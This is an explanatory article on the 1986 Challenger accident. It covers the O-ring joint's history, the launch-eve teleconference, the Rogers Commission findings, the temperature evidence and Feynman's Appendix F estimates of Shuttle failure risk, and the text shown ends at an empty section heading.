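# The Rogers Commission's findings on the Challenger accident and Richard Feynman's Appendix F

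## The booster joint and the damage NASA came to accept, 1977 to 1985

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart about 73 seconds after launch from Kennedy Space Center in Florida on 28 January 1986. All seven people aboard died: Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Ellison Onizuka, Judith Resnik, Ronald McNair, Gregory Jarvis and the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. It was the Shuttle's 25th flight, which NASA called 51-L. At launch a Shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter, a large external tank that fed liquid hydrogen and oxygen to the orbiter's engines, and two solid rocket boosters attached to the tank. Morton Thiokol, a contractor with a plant in Utah, designed and built the booster motors under the supervision of Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

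The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, traced the loss to a seal in the right booster's aft field joint, the lowest of the joints that workers assembled at the launch site. Between 0.678 and 2.5 seconds after ignition, smoke puffed from the joint about three times a second, roughly the rate at which the boosters flex at lift-off. At about 58 seconds, a flame appeared in the same place. The Commission could not tell whether the joint had leaked all along or whether combustion debris had plugged it until steering and wind loads broke the plug. The escaping gas then breached the external tank. Aerodynamic forces, not an explosion, tore the orbiter apart, and the crew cabin hit the Atlantic at more than 200 mph, according to CBS News.

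The cause of the seal's failure is less certain than its location. The Rogers Commission blamed a design too sensitive to temperature, dimensions, materials, reuse, processing and flight loads, without singling out one of them. The coldest part of the joint was at about 28°F, and the two segments probably fitted so tightly that they squashed the rubber sealing rings flat in their grooves. In small test rigs with that fit, the seals failed at 25°F and did not consistently prevent gas from leaking past until the temperature reached 55°F. But the rigs were only rough copies of a real joint, and other joints on 51-L were about as cold and as tight.

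President Ronald Reagan created the Commission by executive order on 3 February 1986. He ordered it to establish the probable cause of the accident, recommend corrective action and report within 120 days (Reagan Library, 1986). William Rogers, a former secretary of state, was chairman, and Neil Armstrong, a former astronaut, was vice chairman. The other eleven members were the physicists Richard Feynman, Arthur Walker and Albert Wheelon, the engineers Eugene Covert, Robert Rummel and Joseph Sutter, the astronaut Sally Ride, the test pilot Charles Yeager, the Air Force general Donald Kutyna, the lawyer David Acheson and the aviation editor Robert Hotz.

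The Rogers Commission started out overseeing NASA's own investigation. In a closed session on 10 February, its members learned that the joint had a troubled history and that Thiokol had at first advised against the launch. From then on, by the commission's own account, they investigated for themselves, working in four panels and eventually interviewing more than 160 people. They chose not to review NASA's budget or every aspect of the Shuttle programme. Reagan received the report on 6 June.

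### The joint and the people who reviewed it

Each motor reached the launch site as four steel segments packed with propellant, which gave each booster three field joints. At each joint, a rim (the tang) on the upper segment slid into a U-shaped channel (the clevis) on the lower segment. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.280 inch thick, sat in grooves on the clevis's inner leg and pressed against the tang. Workers packed the space between the segments' insulation with putty to keep hot gas away from the rings.

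The designers counted on the motor's pressure to close the seal. At ignition, the pressure would drive the putty outward and compress the air ahead of it, and the air would push the first, or primary, O-ring into the gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring in the next groove would seal the gap in the same way. All this had to happen in a fraction of a second, because the gap changes as the pressure rises.

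Thiokol had adapted the joint from the Air Force's Titan III, a very reliable rocket. In a Titan joint, the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted tightly together, so the single O-ring was seldom exposed to the full pressure. Thiokol's joint had two O-rings with only putty in front of them. Its tang was longer to make room for the second ring, so it bent more easily. In 1973 NASA's selection officials had praised the double ring as an innovation that increased reliability, although Thiokol won the contract because of its low cost.

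A different joint, also with two O-rings, connected the nozzle to the motor case. Its rings were damaged more often than those in the field joints, but engineers had more confidence in its secondary ring. The worst erosion before the accident occurred in a nozzle joint, but the failure of a field joint destroyed Challenger.

NASA managed the Shuttle programme at four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol were Level IV. Level III consisted of the project offices, including Marshall's booster office, which Lawrence Mulloy took over in November 1982. Level II was the programme manager at Johnson Space Center, who was Glynn Lunney in the early 1980s and Arnold Aldrich at the time of 51-L. Level I was the Associate Administrator for Space Flight at NASA Headquarters, by then Jesse Moore. Before every flight, these levels held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that began with contractors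 certifying their hardware in writing and ended with a Level I meeting about two weeks before launch. Reviewers at each step were supposed to consider unresolved problems and anything unusual from earlier flights. In practice, senior managers depended on what the project offices chose to include in their charts.

### The 1977 test and the missing backup

In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water and pressurised it to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel held, but the tang and the inner leg of the clevis bent away from each other, when Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would bend together. The gap at the primary O-ring opened by as much as 0.052 inch. Engineers called this joint rotation, and it meant that the joint squeezed the O-rings less tightly in the milliseconds when they had to seal.

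Thiokol's engineers doubted that joint rotation would cause significant problems and scheduled no further test of it. Marshall's engineers disagreed. In October 1977 Leon Ray called "no change" in the design unacceptable and recommended a new tang. He then wrote two memos, in January 1978 and January 1979, and his branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent them to Glenn Eudy, Marshall's chief engineer for the motor. In the first, Ray and Miller warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure" unless shims, thin metal strips, tightened the joint. In the second, they reported that rotation could lift the secondary ring completely off its sealing surface. The Rogers Commission found no reply to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received either memo. Ray also took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one of them said the gap was larger than anything in their experience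 and suggested another type of seal.

A NASA review committee raised the matter again in 1980 and asked for full-scale tests of the field joint, including motor firings with the propellant between 40 and 90°F and a burst test with one O-ring removed. NASA's programme staff replied that existing and planned tests were enough. By then Thiokol had switched to larger O-rings and thicker shims, but the joint still rotated.

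NASA's formal classification of the joint changed more slowly than the engineers' views. In November 1980 NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1R, the label for parts whose total failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew but which have a backup. The entry gave little support for that label. According to its text, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary one failed above roughly 40 percent of the motor's maximum expected pressure. More tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring could not be relied on, and on 17 December 1982 they changed the joint to Criticality 1, which meant it had no backup.

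The joint therefore breached a Shuttle requirement that such a subsystem be able to survive a failure. NASA issued a waiver, which allowed the Shuttle to fly anyway. Michael Weeks signed it at Level I on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight, STS-6. Aldrich and a colleague told investigators that its purpose was to let STS-6 fly. Weeks denied any connection, and said that people in the programme had thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had".

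Several managers continued to believe that the backup seal would work. Mulloy, Lunney and Marshall's Judson Lovingood all testified that they had expected two working seals except when manufacturing tolerances added up badly. Neither the 1982 entry nor the waiver contains that exception. When Rogers suggested to Lunney that experience must have shown that the backup worked after all, Lunney answered, "No, I don't know of any experience showing that." Contractor staff at Marshall were still listing the field joint as 1R five weeks after the accident.

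### A limit that followed the damage

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inch off a primary ring in a field joint. No recovered booster ever showed deeper erosion in a field joint. Marshall did not report the damage at the next Level I review or enter it in its problem-tracking system. The next field-joint damage was found after the tenth flight, in February 1984, which was called 41-B under NASA's new flight codes. A field joint and a nozzle joint both came back with eroded primary rings.

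This time Thiokol filed a problem report. The company attributed the erosion to thin jets of hot gas that came through small blow holes in the putty, and said each jet eroded one spot on the ring. Thiokol calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch. In the laboratory, a ring with simulated erosion of 0.095 inch had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi). On 30 March 1984 the Level I review approved the next flight on that basis, accepting that some erosion might occur.

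The margin between the predicted worst case and the tested limit was thus 0.005 inch, or about 5 percent. After the accident, Mulloy described a much larger margin to the Commission. He said rings had sealed with 0.125 inch missing, about two and a half times the worst erosion seen in a field joint. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, reminded him that the flight reviews had relied on 0.095. By either figure, NASA was now accepting erosion below a set limit, though the original standard was that erosion should not happen at all. Feynman later attacked this use of a "safety factor" in his appendix to the report.

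Some people objected at the time. George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, wrote to Mulloy in March 1984 that if gas burned through the primary ring, it would reach the secondary ring through the same hole. He thought the Shuttle joint was more likely to fail than Titan's and proposed a panel to reconsider the putty.

NASA's leak check was probably making holes in the joint putty. After assembly, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to see whether they held. At low pressure the putty could hide a leaking primary ring, so NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 psi, which blew more holes in the putty. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with damaged O-rings rose from 12 percent at 50 psi to 88 percent at 200. For field joints, the Rogers Commission reported a rise from 14 to 56 percent, but the 56 percent looks too high. The commission's joint-by-joint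 table shows field-joint damage on six of the fifteen flights checked at 200 psi before 51-L, or 40 percent, which is still an increase. NASA also changed the putty and reused more casings over the same years, so the leak check may not account for the whole increase. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell acknowledged that they had known of the link. They kept the higher pressure because they wanted proof that the primary ring could seal.

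### What happened in 1985

Flight 51-C lifted off on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Two field joints showed both erosion and blow-by, in which hot gas gets past the primary ring before it seals. In one of them, the heat had reached the secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, found the grease between the rings blackened "just like coal". He considered blow-by worse than a jet of hot gas hitting a ring that had already sealed, because the ring was losing material before it had closed the gap.

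Mulloy ordered a full history of O-ring damage for the next readiness review, and Thiokol's engineers produced their most detailed analysis so far. They said for the first time that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The 18-page briefing at Marshall was cut to a single chart for the Level I review on 21 February. The chart omitted temperature and listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", although in 1982 NASA had formally stopped claiming that the field joint had a backup.

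Thiokol then measured how cold affected the rubber. Engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and drew the plates apart at about the rate at which the joint opens. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. A real joint finishes opening in about 0.6 seconds, so even at 75°F the ring did not spring back fast enough on its own to stay in contact. The test left out gas pressure, which was the main force pushing the ring into place in flight and presumably the reason warm flights did not routinely leak. The result mattered most for the secondary ring, which might have to seal after the gap had opened. Thiokol's test report is dated 3 June 1985, and Russell described the results to Marshall in a letter of 9 August.

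The worst damage yet came in between, on flight 51-B, launched on 29 April. When Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from the flight, the primary ring had lost 0.171 inch. Thiokol had predicted a maximum of 0.070 for a nozzle joint, revised down from 0.090. The secondary ring had lost 0.032 inch against a predicted 0.004. The primary ring had never sealed, and the prediction applied only to rings that did. The joint had been at 75°F, so cold did not cause the damage. The Rogers Commission calculated that the same overshoot in a field joint, which had no dependable backup, would mean 0.225 inch of erosion, most of the ring's thickness.

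Mulloy and Marshall's problem committee responded in July by placing a launch constraint on the nozzle joint, which formally required the problem to be resolved, or its acceptance justified, before each flight. Ride asked Mulloy why he had not put one on the field joint too, since the failed prediction also cast doubt on the field-joint analysis. He answered that the putty had hidden a bad ring in the nozzle joint because the leak check used only 100 psi, and that the field joints were already checked at 200 psi. The higher pressure was a reason to expect fewer rings that never sealed, but it did not make the erosion estimate more reliable, because that estimate held only if the ring sealed.

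Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required project offices to report launch constraints to Level II, but Marshall did not report this one. A change in 1983 had also ended the routine reporting of flight-safety problems from Level III to Level II. At the readiness review for 51-L, neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of the constraint or the waivers. Moore had heard about the 51-B erosion the previous July, but the 200 psi leak check was presented to him as the fix. Nobody told him that the field joints had been getting the same check since early 1984, when their damage became frequent.

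On 31 July, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if the 51-B failure happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary O-ring could not follow the gap as it opened. He warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life" and asked for a dedicated team. Lund announced a task force on 20 August.

The day before, managers from Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA Headquarters. They went through every known case of erosion and called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical". They also recommended continuing to fly, provided the joints passed the 200 psi leak check, were clean and had enough squeeze on the rings. Their conclusions and recommendations mentioned temperature only in a request for more hot and cold tests. So Headquarters received a serious account of the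 problem, but the briefing did not reach Aldrich at Level II.

The task force made little headway. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report of 1 October with "HELP!" and complained that the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". He came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, and told his colleagues on the team. When asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem reports, though the work was unfinished. Russell, who drafted the request, told Rogers he did so "because I was asked to do it". Mulloy and his deputy on the motor, Lawrence Wear, said that they rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986 Marshall's tracking staff marked the problems closed by mistake. Because the records showed the problems as closed,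 Challenger flew five days later with no recorded waiver.

In Chapter VI, the Rogers Commission traced the accident to the design of the joint and to the failure of both Thiokol and Marshall's booster office to act on their test results. It made six findings. The test and certification programme was inadequate, partly because Thiokol fired its test motors horizontally. Neither organisation fully understood how the joint sealed. Both accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time", which Feynman compared to Russian roulette. NASA's system for tracking anomalies failed when it let flights continue despite persistent erosion, and again in the string of waivers. The August briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, which puts part of the responsibility on Headquarters. Finally, a careful analysis of past flights would have revealed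 the link between O-ring damage and cold, but neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one when the forecast for 51-L came in.

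## The launch decision of January 1986 and what the Commission found

NASA had planned to launch Challenger on 27 January, but managers postponed the launch just after noon because of crosswinds at Kennedy and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch, after a night in the low twenties. On the coldest earlier flight, the joints had been at 53°F. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the next 24 hours from testimony, which conflicts in places.

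At 2 p.m. the Mission Management Team, the senior group in charge of the countdown, discussed what the cold might do to the launch pad's drains, showers and fire-suppression water, but nobody mentioned the O-rings. Wear, at Marshall, had already asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold, and the question soon reached Utah. At about 2:30 p.m. Ebeling called the seal engineers together. He recalled that they were "very adamant", because the forecast was far below anything in their experience. Ebeling then telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director for the motor project, who was at Kennedy for the launch. McDonald obtained the forecast for the pad and asked that Lund, the head of engineering, take part, because he wanted the engineers to make the decision, not the programme's managers.

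Thiokol and Marshall first conferred by telephone at 5:45 p.m. Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon to launch. Lovingood understood this as advice to delay. He told his superior Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's Shuttle projects office, that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and suggested warning Aldrich at Level II. Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions, and he testified that he himself decided not to take them to Level II. At about 7 p.m. he and Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about Thiokol's concerns.

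### The teleconference

The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people taking part from Utah, Marshall and Kennedy. Thiokol had faxed its charts, some handwritten, just beforehand.

Boisjoly argued that the primary O-ring would take longer to seal in the cold, which would harden the ring, thicken its grease and reduce the squeeze on it. He compared sealing the joint with a hardened ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The delay mattered because Thiokol trusted the secondary ring only for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, before the joint had opened far. If gas was still getting past the primary ring after that, both rings might fail to seal. His main evidence was flight 51-C, the 53°F launch, on which hot gas had blackened the grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees in two joints.

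Someone on the line pointed out that 61-A, launched in October 1985 with its joints at 75°F, also had blow-by. Boisjoly replied that the blow-by on 51-C was much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not and that he knew only that the forecast was "away from goodness in the current data base". Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

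Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. Mulloy then argued that NASA had been flying since 1982 on the understanding that it could count on only one ring, and that Thiokol's data did not change the reasons for expecting that ring to seal. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, agreed with Mulloy and said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

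Mulloy also objected that NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature. Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and he said NASA might then have to wait until April. The press quoted him as asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy said the quotation was out of context, but accepted that he might have used some of those words. He had reason to question the 53°F limit, which was only the lowest temperature at which a Shuttle had flown, not one at which tests had shown the joint to fail. But he had little evidence that the joint would work at 26°F. The coldest tests he cited were two at 30°F, which used a full-size ring and groove in a laboratory rig instead of a real joint.

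At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for a five-minute break from the teleconference, which lasted half an hour. In Utah, Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases, argued again for delay. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers but stopped when he saw he was not getting through to them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot and also gave up. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision without the engineers. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching.

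The managers had two reasons. They believed that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring was in position to seal if the primary did not. Mason cited the tests in which rings had sealed with 0.125 inch missing. By Mulloy's account, those tests took place at ordinary temperatures, so they could not show whether a cold ring would seal in time, which was Boisjoly's concern. The argument about the secondary ring conflicted with the joint's Criticality 1 label. Hardy argued more carefully that he expected the secondary ring to seal early, before the joint had opened much.

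Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. He said the cold was still a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster sent a signed fax.

McDonald had kept arguing with the NASA managers at Kennedy during the break. He asked how they could launch below 40°F, the lower limit of the motor's qualification. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much propellant would cool only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. After the call he pressed for a delay again, and also cited ice on the pad and heavy seas in the booster recovery area. But Mulloy and Hardy recalled that on the open line McDonald had only reminded Kilminster of Hardy's point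 about the secondary ring, which Hardy had taken as support for launching.

### What Levels I and II were told

Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the recovery ships and the ice but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that the launch violated no criterion and needed no waiver, so the O-ring concern was "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved". He said project offices dealt with many problems that never reached Aldrich or Moore. Kutyna was not persuaded, and said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours over whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

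No criterion covered the joint's temperature, as Mulloy said, but Aldrich testified that programme rules required project offices to report critical problems to Level II, and NASA had listed the joint as Criticality 1. At about 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told Lucas that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it. Lucas learned that some at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F, but he also saw Kilminster's fax, and as a centre director he was outside the launch chain. Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and Kennedy's director testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known.

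Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. Earlier that morning, an ice crew had measured about 8°F on the surface of the right booster near its aft end. The crew did not report the reading, because NASA had no launch criterion for surface temperature.

### Proving that a flight is unsafe

Rogers asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he changed his hat. Lund said that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He and his colleagues could not prove that the motor would fail, so they gave way. He realised only days later that the roles had switched. Since both sides agreed that the data were inconclusive, the outcome depended on which of them had to prove its case. Feynman pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of Challenger's six field joints held.

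Not everyone on the call saw it this way. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, quote Russell as saying that the call had felt much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy as saying that no sane person would "knowingly accept increased flight risk" to save a few hours. They reply that the launch temperature was below the motor's 40°F limit, and that managers could have considered the launch ready only by assuming it would succeed unless someone proved otherwise. Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. The NASA managers' intentions remain in dispute, but Lund signed off on the reversal as head of engineering, and his testimony is direct evidence of how he understood his task.

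At a 9 a.m. meeting about ice on the launch pad, Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch because nobody knew where the ice would go when the engines lit. Aldrich took this as a warning of a small extra risk, not a request to stop. The Rogers Commission agreed that Rockwell's advice was ambiguous and found that ice did not cause the accident. It still called the decision to launch questionable, because NASA again appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

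### The temperature evidence

On the night of 27 January, managers compared only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Temperatures for those flights ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so 61-A looked like a good counterexample to Boisjoly's argument. But the managers also needed to include the flights without O-ring damage to see how often damage occurred at each temperature.

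When the Rogers Commission later counted all the previous launches, it found that field joints had suffered erosion, blow-by or excessive heating on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. One of those 20, STS-4, lost its boosters at sea, so the count for warm launches is three of the 19 that could be inspected.

A simple calculation shows how unlikely this pattern would be if temperature made no difference. Inspectors found damage on seven of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered. The chance that all four cold flights would fall among those seven is

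C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855, or about 0.4 percent,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the results. The leak check is another complication. All four cold launches came after NASA had raised the test pressure for field joints to 200 psi, which probably increased the damage. But among the 15 flights checked at that pressure, six had damage, and the same calculation gives about 1 percent. The link with cold therefore does not depend on the change in pressure. The commission went further and said that damage was almost certain below 65°F, which is a lot to conclude from four flights.

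In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley avoided choosing a cutoff. They used logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve for the probability of damage at each temperature, and found strong evidence that temperature mattered. Because every damaged joint before 51-L had held, they also carried out a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the estimated chances of separate failures into a chance of losing the vehicle. At 31°F, the approximate air temperature at launch, they put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 percent or more. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent. They used only data from before the accident, but 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any launch in those data, so the estimate depends heavily on the curve holding outside the range of the data.

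Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, a chapter of his book *Visual Explanations*, Tufte (1997) argued that none of the 13 charts Thiokol sent to NASA plotted damage against temperature, and that they left out 92 percent of the launch temperatures, including those of every undamaged flight. He drew the missing graph, plotting an index of damage against temperature and marking the forecast of 26 to 29°F far out on the cold side. He claimed that with such a graph "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger".

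Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart, because they had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two of the damaged flights, 51-C and 61-A. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures, along with much other data, in September 1985 and had received nothing. Robison and colleagues also say that Tufte's index measures the wrong thing, because the engineers feared blow-by more than erosion. The blow-by on 61-A supported the engineers' case, since its soot was light grey and covered an arc of only 30 to 40 degrees, while the soot on 51-C was jet black and covered 110 degrees. Their charge that Tufte mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures is weaker, because the commission also described the temperatures in its full count as O-ring temperatures.

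The reply also explains why the engineers settled on 53°F. They believed no Shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed, but NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying, so they asked it instead not to launch at temperatures outside its experience. This clears them of much of Tufte's charge of incompetence. His graph would still have answered the objection about 61-A, and NASA and Thiokol had had a year since 51-C to collect the temperatures for it, but whether the graph would have stopped the launch is a guess.

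### The Commission's findings on the decision

In Chapter V, the Rogers Commission made four findings about the decision:

- The process had a serious flaw, because a well-managed system would have flagged the growing doubts about the joint.
- NASA had waived launch constraints at the expense of safety, and nothing forced every level of management to consider them.
- Marshall tended to keep potentially serious problems to itself instead of passing them up.
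- Thiokol's management reversed its position "at the urging of Marshall" and against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

The finding about Thiokol is the only one that attributes a motive, and the evidence for that motive is indirect. Mason and Lund recalled a calm discussion of the facts that ended in a judgment call. Boisjoly inferred from the NASA managers' comments that management was under great pressure. The order of events supports the commission's finding, since Thiokol's managers had endorsed the engineers' advice until Marshall objected, then reversed their position without new flight data.

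The commission was surprised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference, and the Mission Management Team did not include one. Chapter VII of the Rogers Commission report describes how weak NASA's safety offices had become. At Marshall, the head of quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. The chief engineer at NASA Headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. NASA had cut safety staff after declaring the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, although more flights meant more problems to track.

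The safety offices should have noticed the trend in O-ring damage. Inspectors found field-joint damage on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next 15, but the safety staff did little or no trend analysis. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of quality assurance, said that with the data assembled properly, the trend "just jumps off the page at you". The commission thought a working safety programme might have prevented the accident. That is plausible, but Marshall's managers had previously overruled engineers' warnings or kept them within the centre, and they might have treated warnings from a safety office under their management the same way.

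### Pressure from the schedule

Chapter VIII of the Rogers Commission report deals with the flight rate. NASA had promised routine and economical access to space, which required frequent launches, and in 1985 it was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, and the commission doubted it could have flown the 15 planned for 1986. Some contract workers at Kennedy were working 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue was a major factor in an error that drained liquid oxygen from the Shuttle on 6 January 1986, less than five minutes before a planned launch.

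NASA was also short of spare parts. It had 32,000 of the 50,000 items it needed, partly because it had cut the parts budget to pay for other things. To prepare Challenger for 51-L, workers took 45 of about 300 required parts from other orbiters. Each swap doubled the work and risked damaging both vehicles. Horace Lamberth, Kennedy's director of Shuttle engineering, expected the shortage to bring the programme to its knees that spring.

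Crews were also losing training time. NASA's two simulators could prepare crews for only 12 to 15 flights a year, and late changes to crews and cargo delayed the software the simulators needed. Some changes were political. NASA gave Congressman Bill Nelson a seat on 61-C, the flight before Challenger's, and moved Gregory Jarvis from that crew to Challenger's flight, 51-L, three months before launch.

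The pace also left little time to learn from each flight. NASA held the readiness review for 51-L on 15 January, while 61-C was still in orbit. Inspectors then found O-ring erosion in a field joint from 61-C, one of the four launches the commission counted as cold. The finding came too late for the review, but Marshall had it by the day before Challenger's launch.

After the accident, rumours spread that the White House had wanted Challenger in orbit for a live link during President Reagan's State of the Union address, due on the evening of the launch. The commission found no evidence of this or any other outside pressure, and concluded that NASA officials alone had made the decision. It relied mainly on sworn denials from the people involved, but NASA's broadcast plans also count against the rumour. The agency did not schedule such links in the first 48 hours of a flight, to give crews time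 to adjust, and the three broadcasts planned for Challenger were unrelated to the address.

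## Feynman's Appendix F and its estimates of failure, June 1986

Richard Feynman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the California Institute of Technology, found the commission's public briefings slow and preferred to question engineers himself. Before the first meeting he spent a day with specialists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and he mentioned scorched O-rings in the second line of his notes.

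Feynman's best-known contribution came at a public hearing on 11 February. In a published lecture, Feynman (1987) credited the idea to General Kutyna, who had telephoned to ask him what cold does to rubber seals. Feynman asked NASA for data, but the reply described how the rubber recovers over hours, and the joint opens in a fraction of a second. So he took a piece of O-ring from NASA's model of the joint, squeezed it in a clamp and put it in a glass of ice water. According to the Rogers Commission's transcript, he told Mulloy that the rubber did not stretch back when he released the pressure, and that for "a few seconds at least" it had no resilience at 32°F. Rogers said the commission would consider the point in a later session on the weather.

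Feynman's demonstration was a crude version of Thiokol's 1985 test of cold O-rings. It used no gas pressure and no warm ring for comparison, so it could not show that cold had caused the leak. Feynman did not think cold had caused it, and on 9 June he told The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour that cold was a possible contributor, along with the putty and other weaknesses in the seal.

By then Feynman had moved on to whether managers and engineers disagreed about the rest of the Shuttle as much as they had about the boosters. He studied the main engines and the avionics (the orbiter's computers, sensors and controls) and wrote up his findings in what became Appendix F, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. It opens with estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew, which ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that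 at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

### What the estimates measured

That contrast is oversimplified. Some of the figures behind it are for a single rocket, some for the engines and some for a whole flight, and the engineers disagreed with each other.

The booster figures started with Louis Ullian, the range safety officer. He had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges, so that controllers could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. Ullian counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Since those flights included the first ones of new designs, Feynman put the rate for mature rockets at 1 in 50. He thought special care with parts and inspection might bring it a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two boosters, so he doubled these rates,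 which makes even his best case nearly 2 percent per flight.

A federal panel that reviewed launches of nuclear material put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000 after its analysts studied 1,903 solid-rocket launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. NASA's figure was 1 in 100,000.

At Marshall, Feynman asked three engineers and a manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. By Feynman's later account, the engineers all answered about 1 in 200, although the appendix gives their estimate as 1 in 300. Lovingood wrote that the risk could not be quantified. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 percent confident "minus epsilon" (epsilon is a mathematician's term for a tiny amount), and then that epsilon was 1 in 100,000.

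| What could fail | Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One rocket, all designs | Ullian, from flight records | about 1 in 25 |
| One solid rocket, mature design | Feynman | 1 in 50 |
| One solid rocket, best attainable | Feynman | a little below 1 in 100 |
| Shuttle booster | Federal nuclear safety panel | 1 in 1,000 |
| Shuttle booster | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Main engines, per flight | Independent consultant to NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
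| Main engines, per flight | Marshall's engineers | 1 in 300 |
| Main engines, per flight | Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Main engines, per flight | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| One main engine, unknown faults only | Feynman | 1 in 500 |
| Whole flight | Feynman | about 1 in 100 |

Management gave the lowest estimates of failure for both the boosters and the engines, but engineers also disagreed with one another about the engines. The estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers was ten times management's, and the estimate from Marshall's engineers was more than thirty times Rocketdyne's. Rocketdyne's engineers may have given a lower figure than Marshall's because they knew the engine best, or because they thought too well of their own product.

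### Where 1 in 100,000 came from

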